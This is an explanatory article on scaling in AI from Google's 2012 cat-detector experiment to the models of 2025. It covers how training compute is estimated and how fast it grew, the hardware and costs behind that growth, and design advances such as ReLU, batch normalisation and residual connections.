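# Scaling in AI from the 2012 cat detector to the systems of 2025: compute, data and algorithms

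## The 2012 cat detector and the terms needed to compare it with later systems

Scaling in artificial intelligence means improving a neural network by making it larger and training it on more data with more computation, while keeping its basic design largely the same. A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training starts with random weights and corrects them example by example. Between 2012 and 2025, the computation used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of roughly a hundred million, and neural networks went from picking out cats in video stills to passing professional exams and writing production code. Researchers disagree about how much of that progress came from computation, since the data and the methods changed too.

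The cat detector came from a 2012 Google experiment that was very large for its time. Explaining how it worked introduces most of the terms needed to describe later systems.

### How the network learned

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled images. Labelled data are examples that come with the right answer attached. Two members of the team, Dean and Ng (2012), gave the example of a program that tells cars from motorcycles in a blog post, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*. Engineers usually start building such a program by collecting tens of thousands of pictures that people have marked "car" or "motorcycle", which takes a lot of work, whereas unlabelled pictures are readily available.

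The team took one colour frame, 200 by 200 pixels, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Similar work typically used images of 32 by 32 pixels. An ordinary face-detection program found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 patches sampled from the collection, so faces did not dominate it.

The network was an autoencoder, which means that its task was to reproduce its own input. One set of weights encodes the image as a set of features, and a second set tries to rebuild the image from those features. The image itself serves as the right answer, and that is why the method needs no labels. A network that merely copied pixels would learn nothing useful, so the designers of an autoencoder add some constraint. Here it was sparsity, a penalty on features for responding. Training adjusted the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

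$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\lVert \hat{x}_i-x_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}\Big)$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $m$ examples and $\hat{x}_i=W_2W_1^{T}x_i$ is the network's reconstruction of it, where $W_1$ holds the encoding weights and $W_2$ the decoding weights. The first term is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original. The second term adds up the responses of $k$ groups of features and encourages similar features to gather in the same group. Group $j$ responds to example $i$ with strength $s_{ij}=\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j(W_1^{T}x_i)^2}$, where the weights $H_j$ are fixed and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The team set $\lambda$, which controls how much sparsity counts relative to accurate reconstruction, to 0.1. A loss is a quantity like this one, which measures how badly a network is doing and which training tries to reduce.

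The entries of $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Their count, written $N$, is the usual measure of a model's size. This network had about a billion parameters, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. Its nine layers formed three identical stages of three layers each. In each stage, a filtering layer detected patterns in small patches (18 by 18 pixels), a pooling layer combined neighbouring responses so that a small shift of the pattern made little difference, and a third layer evened out local contrast. The parameter count was so high partly because the network had separate weights for every position in the image, whereas most image networks reuse the same weights at every position.

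The method for reducing the loss is gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. At each step the program runs a small batch of examples through the network (100 images in this case), computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Dean, Corrado and colleagues, in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, describe the software behind the experiment and write the step as

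$$w' = w - \eta\,\Delta w$$

where $w$ stands for the current parameters, $\Delta w$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. At 100 images a step, one pass through 10 million images takes 100,000 steps.

That was too much work for one machine. The team spread each copy of the network over 169 machines and ran five copies at once, each on a different fifth of the images. All five sent their gradients to a shared set of servers that held the current parameters. The copies did not wait for one another, so they often computed gradients from slightly outdated parameters. Dean and colleagues concede that little theory showed this was safe, but it worked well in practice. The run used 1,000 machines, with 16,000 processor cores in total, for three days.

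Training runs years apart are better compared in FLOP than in machines and days, because machines get faster. A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP that go into training a model is its training compute, written $C$. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on a database by the research group Epoch AI, counts a multiplication and an addition as two FLOP. A neuron in the cat detector's first layer received a patch of 18 by 18 pixels in three colours, so it had 972 weights and took 1,944 FLOP per image. Neurons at different positions shared no weights, so each of the billion parameters took part in roughly one multiplication and addition per image. Encoding and rebuilding one image therefore took something like 2 billion FLOP, and computing the gradient added more. Le and colleagues gave no FLOP total for the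 run, so comparing it with later ones requires an estimate.

### Looking for a cat neuron

An autoencoder has no output marked "cat", so Le and colleagues needed labelled pictures to find out whether any of its neurons had come to respond to particular things. They began with faces, using a test set of 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces. The rest were random objects from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. For each neuron, they placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its weakest and strongest responses to the test set. They counted an image as a face if the neuron's response to it was above the threshold, and kept the threshold that gave the most correct answers.

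The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. A fairer comparison is with a simple template. The researchers tried 100,000 patches from the training images as templates, and the best of them reached 74%. The team chose the neuron and the threshold on the same images on which they reported its accuracy, which inflates the result. But this selection explains little of the score, because when they applied the same procedure to the network before training, with random weights, the best neuron reached only 67%.

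The researchers then removed every training image in which the face-detection program found a face, and trained the network again. The best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, about the level of the templates, so the original face neuron's accuracy had depended on the faces in the videos.

To test cat detection, the team used 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 of other things. The best neuron classified 74.8% of them correctly, making about 7,160 errors. Always answering "no" would have been right 64.8% of the time, with 10,000 errors. The ghostly cat that newspapers printed was an image the researchers computed by searching numerically for the input that made this neuron respond most strongly.

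Markoff's New York Times article *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (2012) made the experiment famous, but some accounts of it got details wrong. The experiment used 1,000 computers with a total of 16,000 cores. Both Markoff's article and Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* refer to processors in the text but computers in the headline. Markoff also wrote that the researchers had turned the processors "loose on the Internet", but they had trained the network on a fixed set of stills prepared in advance. Even Dean and Ng wrote of showing the network YouTube for a week, while the paper gives three days.

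### The 70% improvement

The other result, on ImageNet, has caused a more consequential confusion. The task was to assign each photograph to one of about 22,000 categories. The best earlier accuracy known to Le and colleagues was 9.3%, and their network reached 15.8%. That is 1.7 times the earlier figure, which the paper's abstract reports as a "70% relative improvement" and Markoff rounded up to a rough doubling. The absolute gain was 6.5 percentage points, and the network still got about 84 photographs in every 100 wrong. But the test was hard, and random guessing would have scored below 0.005%.

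This result used labelled images as well as unlabelled video. The team started from a network that had already learned features from YouTube and ImageNet pictures, added a classifier for each category on top, and trained the whole network on labelled ImageNet photographs. Dean and colleagues describe the ImageNet network as having 1.7 billion parameters and taking 100-by-100-pixel images, so it was probably a different network from the one with the cat neuron.

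Le and colleagues called the first, unlabelled stage "unsupervised pretraining". To measure its contribution, they also trained a network from random weights on labelled photographs alone. That network reached 13.6%, so about two thirds of the gain over the old record came without pretraining. On an older version of ImageNet with some 10,000 categories, the network beat the record only with pretraining. It scored 16.1% without it, just short of the existing record of 16.7%, and 19.2% with it.

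People close to the project drew different lessons from it. In *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a post written that week on Educating Silicon, a Google employee argued that raw computation had become the main limit on machine learning. The employee wrote that this had hardly been true for the previous twenty years, when a machine a million times faster would have been of no obvious use. Ng was more doubtful, telling Markoff that it would be fantastic if running current algorithms at a larger size were enough, but "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet".

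Work from Ng's own group soon gave his doubt some support. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated the unlabelled experiment on three machines with graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at once. They trained a network of 1.8 billion parameters on a new set of 10 million YouTube thumbnails. A network of 11.2 billion parameters, trained on the same thumbnails, did worse than the smaller one.

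| Accuracy of the best neuron | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | about 65% | about 65% | about 65% |
| Le and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Coates and colleagues, 1.8 billion parameters | 88.2% | 80.2% | 73.0% |
| Coates and colleagues, 11.2 billion parameters | 86.5% | 74.5% | 69.4% |

The rows from the two teams are only roughly comparable because the test images differed somewhat. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison, and they show that a network six times as large did worse on every measure. Coates and colleagues suspected the design, which had barely changed from that of the smaller network. The data had not grown either. Microsoft's researchers, however, found that larger models were more accurate. On the labelled ImageNet task they trained a network with 2 billion connections and, as they report in *Project Adam*,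 doubled the accuracy of the previous record-holder with a thirtieth of the machines. The Register's *Microsoft's new 'Adam' AI trounces Google ... and beats HUMANS* (2014) gives the figures as 29.8% for Microsoft and 15.8% for Google. Much of the saving in machines came from dividing the work between them better.

### From pixels to text

Most of the important models after 2018 learn from text, and their basic unit is the token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Before training, a program splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, which may have tens of thousands of entries or more. The number of tokens used in training is written $D$.

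A language model's task is to predict the next token. It takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every entry on the list. After "the cat sat on the", a decent model gives a high probability to "mat" or "sofa" and a tiny one to "of". The text then supplies the right answer, just as the image did for the autoencoder, so here too nobody has to label anything. The parameters change by gradient descent, as before. The loss is different:

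$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the model gave it, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1 every time, the loss is zero. If it always gives it 1/4, the loss is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The formula closely resembles one used in image recognition. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the 60-million-parameter network now known as AlexNet to maximise the average log-probability of the correct label. A language model predicts the next token instead of a label.

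A model can lower its loss on the training text by memorising it, so researchers compare language models by their loss on text the models have not seen. Some report the exponential of this loss, $e^L$, which is called the perplexity. In the example above the perplexity is 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. The cat detector's loss, which is measured in squared pixel differences, has no common scale with a loss in log-probabilities, so the two kinds of model have to be compared by FLOP or by what they can do.

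"Pretraining" now means the first stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large collection of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions. Le and colleagues used pretraining to help a classifier do one task. In a language model, pretraining has traditionally taken most of the computation, and a single pretrained model can be used for many different tasks.

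The cat detector took in a small still image and produced a reconstruction of it, along with the responses of its neurons. Someone then had to use labelled pictures to find the neuron that responded to cats. A related ImageNet model could name a category, but it was usually wrong. A leading model of late 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, can take a photograph and a question in ordinary language, identify a cat in the photograph and describe what the cat is doing. With the same parameters, it can also answer bar exam questions or find the fault in a computer program. In a summary of their work for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues name compute, data and algorithmic advances as the drivers of progress in AI. All three changed together between the cat detector and the models of 2025, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

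## Training compute: how it is counted, how fast it grew and what made the growth possible

Google published no FLOP total for the cat detector, nor have the developers of most leading models since then. Most of the available figures are estimates by outside researchers, who use two methods. If they know a network's design and how much data it trained on, they count the arithmetic operations. If they know which chips the developer used and for how long, they estimate how many operations those chips performed.

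### Counting operations

For most language models the count comes down to one formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A token used twice in training counts twice.

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs on each parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then computes the gradient, working from the loss back towards the input. At every layer, it calculates how the loss changes with the layer's weights, in order to correct them, and how the loss changes with the layer's inputs, which the calculation for the previous layer requires. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these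 two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds another 4 FLOP. Correcting the weights takes little arithmetic by comparison, since it happens only once per batch.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. That gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (1.75\times10^{11}) \times (3\times10^{11}) \approx 3.15\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

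and Epoch AI uses a figure of $3\times10^{23}$.

The formula assumes that every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, but some are not. The first transformer, a 2017 Google translation model with 213 million parameters, trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, so the formula gives $9.6\times10^{18}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, adds up the operations layer by layer and gets $7.0\times10^{18}$. Most of the difference comes from 62 million parameters in tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. The program looks up entries in these tables without doing any arithmetic. Without these parameters, the formula gives $6.8\times10^{18}$. In GPT-3 such tables hold less than 1% of the parameters, so the error is negligible.

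Other designs need bigger corrections. An image network that reuses the same weights at every position does far more arithmetic than its parameter count would imply, so Epoch AI counts its connections rather than its parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so $N$ must count only the parameters active for each token.

Counting operations gives only a partial estimate of the cat detector's training compute. Encoding and rebuilding one image took about 2 billion FLOP. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass, and then by 10 million images, gives $6\times10^{16}$ FLOP for one pass through the collection. The total is uncertain because the network may have gone through the images many times in three days.

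### Estimating from hardware

The other method multiplies four numbers:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

The peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or one another. Epoch AI gives 25% for GPT-3 and considers 30% to 50% typical of large runs.

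The cat detector's run used 16,000 processor cores for three days, or 259,200 seconds. Assume that each core ran at 2.5 billion ticks a second and could do 8 operations per tick, which was normal for server processors of the time. Its peak speed was then $2\times10^{10}$ FLOP per second. Utilisation is harder to guess, but Dean and colleagues left a clue. When they split a network of 1.7 billion parameters over 81 machines, it ran only about 12 times as fast as on one machine, so the splitting wasted some 85% of the capacity. If a single machine reached a third of its peak, overall utilisation was about 5%:

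$$16{,}000 \times 259{,}200 \times (2\times10^{10}) \times 0.05 \approx 4\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That would mean almost 70 passes through the images, which seems like a lot. With the 40% utilisation that Epoch AI suggests for networks other than language models, the result would be $3\times10^{19}$ and there would be over 500 passes, which is hard to believe. A round $10^{18}$ is a reasonable middle estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Epoch AI labels that error band "likely" in its database.

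AlexNet, the labelled-image network from the same year, is a firmer starting point. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on two graphics cards for five to six days. Epoch AI gives $1.58\times10^{12}$ FLOP per second as the typical speed of such a card in 2012. At 40% utilisation, this works out to $6\times10^{17}$ FLOP, close to the middle estimate for the cat detector.

### How fast training compute grew

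Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the first widely known estimate of how fast training compute was growing at OpenAI in 2018. They looked only at the largest training runs since 2012 and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown by a factor of 11.5 a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) used about ten times as much data and found a doubling time closer to six months, or a factor of 4 a year. After thirteen years, compute growing at the first rate would be about a million times larger than compute growing at the second.

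The studies differ in which models they cover and how much data they have. Sevilla and colleagues tracked notable models, roughly those that set a record, drew many citations, mattered historically or had many users. Epoch AI, the group that Sevilla leads, repeated the study in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. It also separately examined frontier models, which it defines as those among the ten largest by training compute when released. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the growth in training compute for notable models at 4.4 times a year since 2010.

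| Estimate | Models covered | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | Largest runs | 2012 to 2018 | 11.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable models | 2010 to 2022 | about 4x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x |
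| Epoch AI, 2025 | Notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.4x |

OpenAI's rate was so high partly because of when its study ended. The largest training runs grew faster before 2018, and two Go-playing programs from Google DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, steepened the curve further. Both programs used most of their compute to simulate games, and Epoch AI excludes them from its preferred trend for frontier models because they distort it so much. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that growth later slowed because early experiments were small relative to the available hardware and could be scaled up quickly, while runs above about $10^{22}$ FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

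Training compute for language models as a whole grew even faster, by 9.5 times a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Much of that growth was catching up, because language models started small and matched the largest systems of any kind only around 2020, about when GPT-3 came out. After that, training compute for the biggest language models grew by roughly 5 times a year.

At 4.4 times a year, the thirteen years from 2012 to 2025 give

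$$4.4^{13} \approx 2.3\times10^{8}$$

The largest known training run of 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. That is 500 million times the middle estimate for the cat detector and about 800 million times the estimate for AlexNet. If the cat detector took $4\times10^{18}$ FLOP, the factor is 125 million. These figures all fit the usual description of growth by a factor of a hundred million or more, but the close match doesn't mean much, because the growth rate of 4.4 times a year describes notable models in general and Grok 4 was the largest of its year. The total is also very sensitive to the rate, since over 13 years 4.1 times a year compounds to 90 million, while 5.3 compounds to 2.6 billion.

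A better test starts from GPT-3, whose size and data OpenAI disclosed. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute rose about 1,700-fold in a little over five years, or 4.3 times a year. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 ($2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, March 2023) and Google's Gemini Ultra ($5\times10^{25}$, December 2023) both lie between the levels that growth of 4 and 5 times a year from GPT-3 would give.

Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may have slowed since. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate as of December 2026 is $9.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is less than double the estimate for Grok 4, which came out fourteen months earlier. The evidence is weak, though, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

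### Graphics chips, shorter numbers and split models

An ordinary processor core runs varied instructions very quickly, mostly one after another. Most of a GPU's area is made up of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on many numbers at once. This suits neural networks because they mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and most of these multiplications do not depend on one another.

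In 2013, Coates and colleagues built a system that could train a network of a billion parameters on three machines in a couple of days. Google had needed 1,000 machines for three days. Each of the three machines held four graphics cards of a type sold for video games. At the speed Epoch AI gives as typical for both 2012 and 2013, the twelve cards had a combined peak of $1.9\times10^{13}$ FLOP per second, about a seventeenth of the peak assumed above for Google's 16,000 cores. If the two runs did a similar amount of work, Google's cores averaged no more than about 4% of their peak, so a good part of the saving came from using a larger share of the hardware's peak speed.

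When a model is too big for one chip, chips waste time waiting for data from each other. Coates and colleagues' network of 1.8 billion parameters took up 7.2 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, more than one of their cards could hold. They had to split it across cards, which then exchanged results at every layer. Faster chips spend more time waiting, because they finish their arithmetic sooner and then sit idle until the data arrives. The team therefore linked its machines with InfiniBand, a fast connection common in supercomputers. With 16 machines, it could train a network of 11.2 billion parameters.

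GPT-3 posed the same problem on a larger scale. At two bytes each, its parameters fill 350 gigabytes, while each GPU OpenAI used held at most 32. Training needs several times more memory, because the program also has to store gradients and other running values. Developers split the work over many chips, much as Google did in 2012, and they have become better at it. Google reached 56.5% utilisation when it trained its LaMDA language model, more than twice the figure for GPT-3.

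Chips also got faster because developers used fewer digits. A computer stores a decimal number in a fixed number of bits, and until about 2019 most training used 32, enough for around seven significant digits. Gradient descent doesn't need most of those digits. Each gradient is only a rough estimate from a small sample of the data, so a little rounding error rarely matters. With 16 bits, each number takes half the memory and half the time to move, and the circuits that multiply such numbers are much smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. In Epoch AI's figures for hardware that researchers used in 2021, the average peak speed is $6.5\times10^{13}$ FLOP per second with 32 bits and $3.7\times10^{14}$ with 16, nearly six times as high. Developers have trained some recent models partly with 8 bits.

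Epoch AI's database counts an operation on 8-bit numbers as one FLOP, the same as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Operations in 2025 were often less precise than in 2012, which accounts for part of the growth in the totals. That part is still a real gain if the model learns just as well, which it usually does.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU from 2022, has a peak speed of $9.89\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. One such chip can do at most $3.56\times10^{18}$ FLOP in an hour (*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, 2026), more than three times the middle estimate for the cat detector's whole run.

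### More chips, longer runs and more money

Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI fitted separate yearly trends to the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip, using those of 63 frontier models that had the necessary details. Because these factors multiply, it compared their trends using logarithms.

| Frontier models since 2018 | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
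|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 33% |
| Speed per chip, including lower precision | 1.41x | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI finds when it measures the compute of the same group directly. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since the models with a known run length don't always have a known chip count. Utilisation may have contributed another factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had an estimate for it.

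The figure for run length, growth of 1.53 times a year, is the least certain. In an analysis of electricity use, Epoch AI attributes a fourfold increase over about ten years to longer runs, but growth of 1.53 times a year would exceed that in little more than three. That rate also could not last, because a 100-day run would grow to a year and a half within four years, long enough for its chips and methods to go out of date.

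The number of chips has mattered even more over the period since 2012. If xAI trained Grok 4 on 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, at 40% utilisation, the run would have taken about 146 days. Compared with AlexNet's run, it would have used 50,000 times as many chips, each about 630 times as fast, for 27 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for just over half of the increase in compute.

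Epoch AI finds that the cost of training the largest models has grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016, and that the most advanced ones now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Each model's cost includes a share of the cluster's price, based on how much of the cluster's working life the training took up. About half of the cost is for GPUs, and the rest is for other hardware and energy. If compute grew by 4.4 times a year and cost by 2.4, the amount of computation a dollar bought grew by about 1.8 times a year. Higher spending then accounts for around 60% of the growth in compute, again on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper computation for the rest.

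The supply of AI chips has grown a little more slowly than training compute. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total capacity in AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024. For training compute to grow by 4 or 5 times a year, runs therefore have to last longer, use lower precision, spread over several sites or take a larger share of the world's chips, and each of these options has a limit.

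### What the figures leave out

Epoch AI counts only the operations used to train the final version of a model. It excludes runs that crashed or disappointed, small experiments used to choose a design, and models that developers never released. This makes models easier to compare, but it leaves out most of what a developer pays for. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That includes the cost of running models for customers. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending.

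In principle, training compute includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model tries out answers and gets a reward for good ones. Epoch AI's definition, which Our World in Data reproduces, is pretraining plus fine-tuning. But multiplying $6N$ by the number of pretraining tokens leaves reinforcement learning out. To count it, one must include the many attempts the model writes at each problem, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token, and the training on some or all of them. Developers seldom disclose the number and length of the attempts, and without those details outsiders cannot calculate this compute.

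This gap matters for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which may have used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI has not published a total for either. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large pretrained model, but by the time it came out, reinforcement learning on smaller models was bringing bigger improvements for the same money. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, against 149 for o3. OpenAI therefore had good reason to put more reinforcement learning into a smaller model, which could reduce total compute even as the product improved. If that happened, a leading developer's newest model is not always its largest training run, and a chart of training compute by release date will miss some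 of the progress.

### How far to trust estimates of closed models

Epoch AI attaches an error band to every figure in its database. It expects 90% of its "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. Its GPT-4 estimate of $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Taken literally, the error band for GPT-4 runs from about twice GPT-3's compute to slightly more than Grok 4's.

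Random errors of this size largely cancel out in a trend that covers hundreds of models, but systematic errors do not, and Anthropic gave a reason to suspect some in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its pretraining loss curve in reply to a similar release from OpenAI. Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used under $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many had used considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

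One participant in that discussion, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models were trained with $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. Nesov has now cut the estimated number of active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, halved the estimated hardware and assumed 16-bit arithmetic. Hardly any of these inputs were public, so Nesov had inferred them from things like prices and profit margins. Nesov also points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

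Some of Epoch AI's own estimates may contain a similar error. When it knows little about a model's design or hardware, it may estimate compute from the model's test scores, using the compute other models needed to reach those scores. For leading language models of 2024, it used comparison models that were about as efficient with compute as Meta's Llama 3, or more efficient. But if a developer has found better methods than those in the comparison group, its model will score higher for the same compute, and the estimate will be too high. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan attributes the low compute of the Claude models to rapid progress in algorithms. That is consistent with this kind of error, but does not show that Epoch AI made it with Claude. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects test scores, because the argument would be circular.

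Even large errors in the compute estimates for 2025 would change the long-run growth rate fairly little. If the biggest runs that year used a third of the estimated compute, growth since 2012 was 4.0 times a year instead of 4.4. If they used a tenth, it was 3.7. The growth rate since 2018 is more sensitive because the error is spread over fewer years. A tenfold overestimate would mean that the rate was about 3 times a year instead of 4.2.

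## Changes in network design and training methods, 2012 to 2025

A larger training run is useful only if the network can learn from it, and in 2013 that was uncertain. Coates and colleagues' network of 11.2 billion parameters did worse than one a sixth of its size. Over the following decade, researchers found designs and training methods that made better use of computation. Some let a network reach the same loss with fewer FLOP. Others made training more stable, so that deeper and larger networks could learn at all. A few kept the chips busier without changing the arithmetic.

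### AlexNet

Unlike the cat detector, AlexNet used convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. An edge looks the same in a corner as in the centre, so the network has to learn to detect it only once. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 weights. With separate weights for each of its 290,400 neurons, that layer would need 105 million, more than the 60 million in the whole network.

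Krizhevsky and colleagues considered their choice of neuron the most important of the network's unusual features. Earlier neurons usually passed their weighted sum through a curve such as tanh, which levels off for large inputs. There the gradient is close to zero, so the weights barely change. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) instead outputs $\max(0,x)$, which has a slope of 1 for every positive input. In a test on small photographs, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh.

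AlexNet was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, so the team put half of the network on each of two cards and let them exchange results only at certain layers. With 60 million parameters and only 1.2 million labelled training images, the network was also prone to overfitting, which means memorising the training examples and doing poorly on new ones. To reduce overfitting, the team used dropout. For every training image, the program set the output of each neuron in two of the largest layers to zero with probability one half, so no neuron could rely on particular others being active. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, using extra computation to make up for a shortage of data.

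The 2012 ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories and counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. AlexNet reached that rate by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger set of ImageNet photographs. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, still far below that of the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers.

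Krizhevsky and colleagues also tried a version with one more layer on the older ImageNet test, which had some 10,000 categories. It scored 32.6%, while Google's network had scored 19.2% despite having far more parameters and being pretrained on unlabelled data. The two teams may have divided the photographs differently, but that would hardly explain such a large gap. Ng's doubts about the algorithms of the time were justified, at least for images.

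### Training deeper networks

AlexNet has eight layers with weights, and removing any of the middle ones cost it about 2 percentage points of accuracy. More layers ought to have helped further, but deep networks were hard to train. Each layer's input depends on the weights of all the layers before it, so a small change early in the network can grow into a large one further on. Batch normalisation keeps these values in a steady range:

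$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta$$

Here $x$ is the value a neuron computes for one example, $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the mean and variance of that value over the current batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which let it undo the normalisation where that lowers the loss.

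*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) tested the method on Inception, a Google image network that needed 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Batch normalisation alone cut this to 13.3 million. Raising the learning rate fivefold and making several smaller changes cut it to 2.1 million, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of 14 times fewer steps. Raising the original network's learning rate by the same factor made its parameters grow too large for the computer to represent. Much of the speed-up therefore came from the normalised network's ability to remain stable at a higher learning rate.

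Ioffe and Szegedy believed that batch normalisation worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs from shifting during training. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) found no link between such shifts and the improvement in training. Its explanation is that normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters move, so a gradient computed at one point remains reliable over a longer step.

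Even with batch normalisation, adding layers eventually made networks worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained networks of 18 and 34 layers, with and without a small change to the design:

| Error on ImageNet, best guess only | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

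Overfitting was not to blame, because the deeper plain network also made more errors on its training images. That is odd. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by using the same 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that solution. A residual connection makes it easy to find. It carries the input $x$ around a group of layers and adds it to their output:

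$$y = F(x) + x$$

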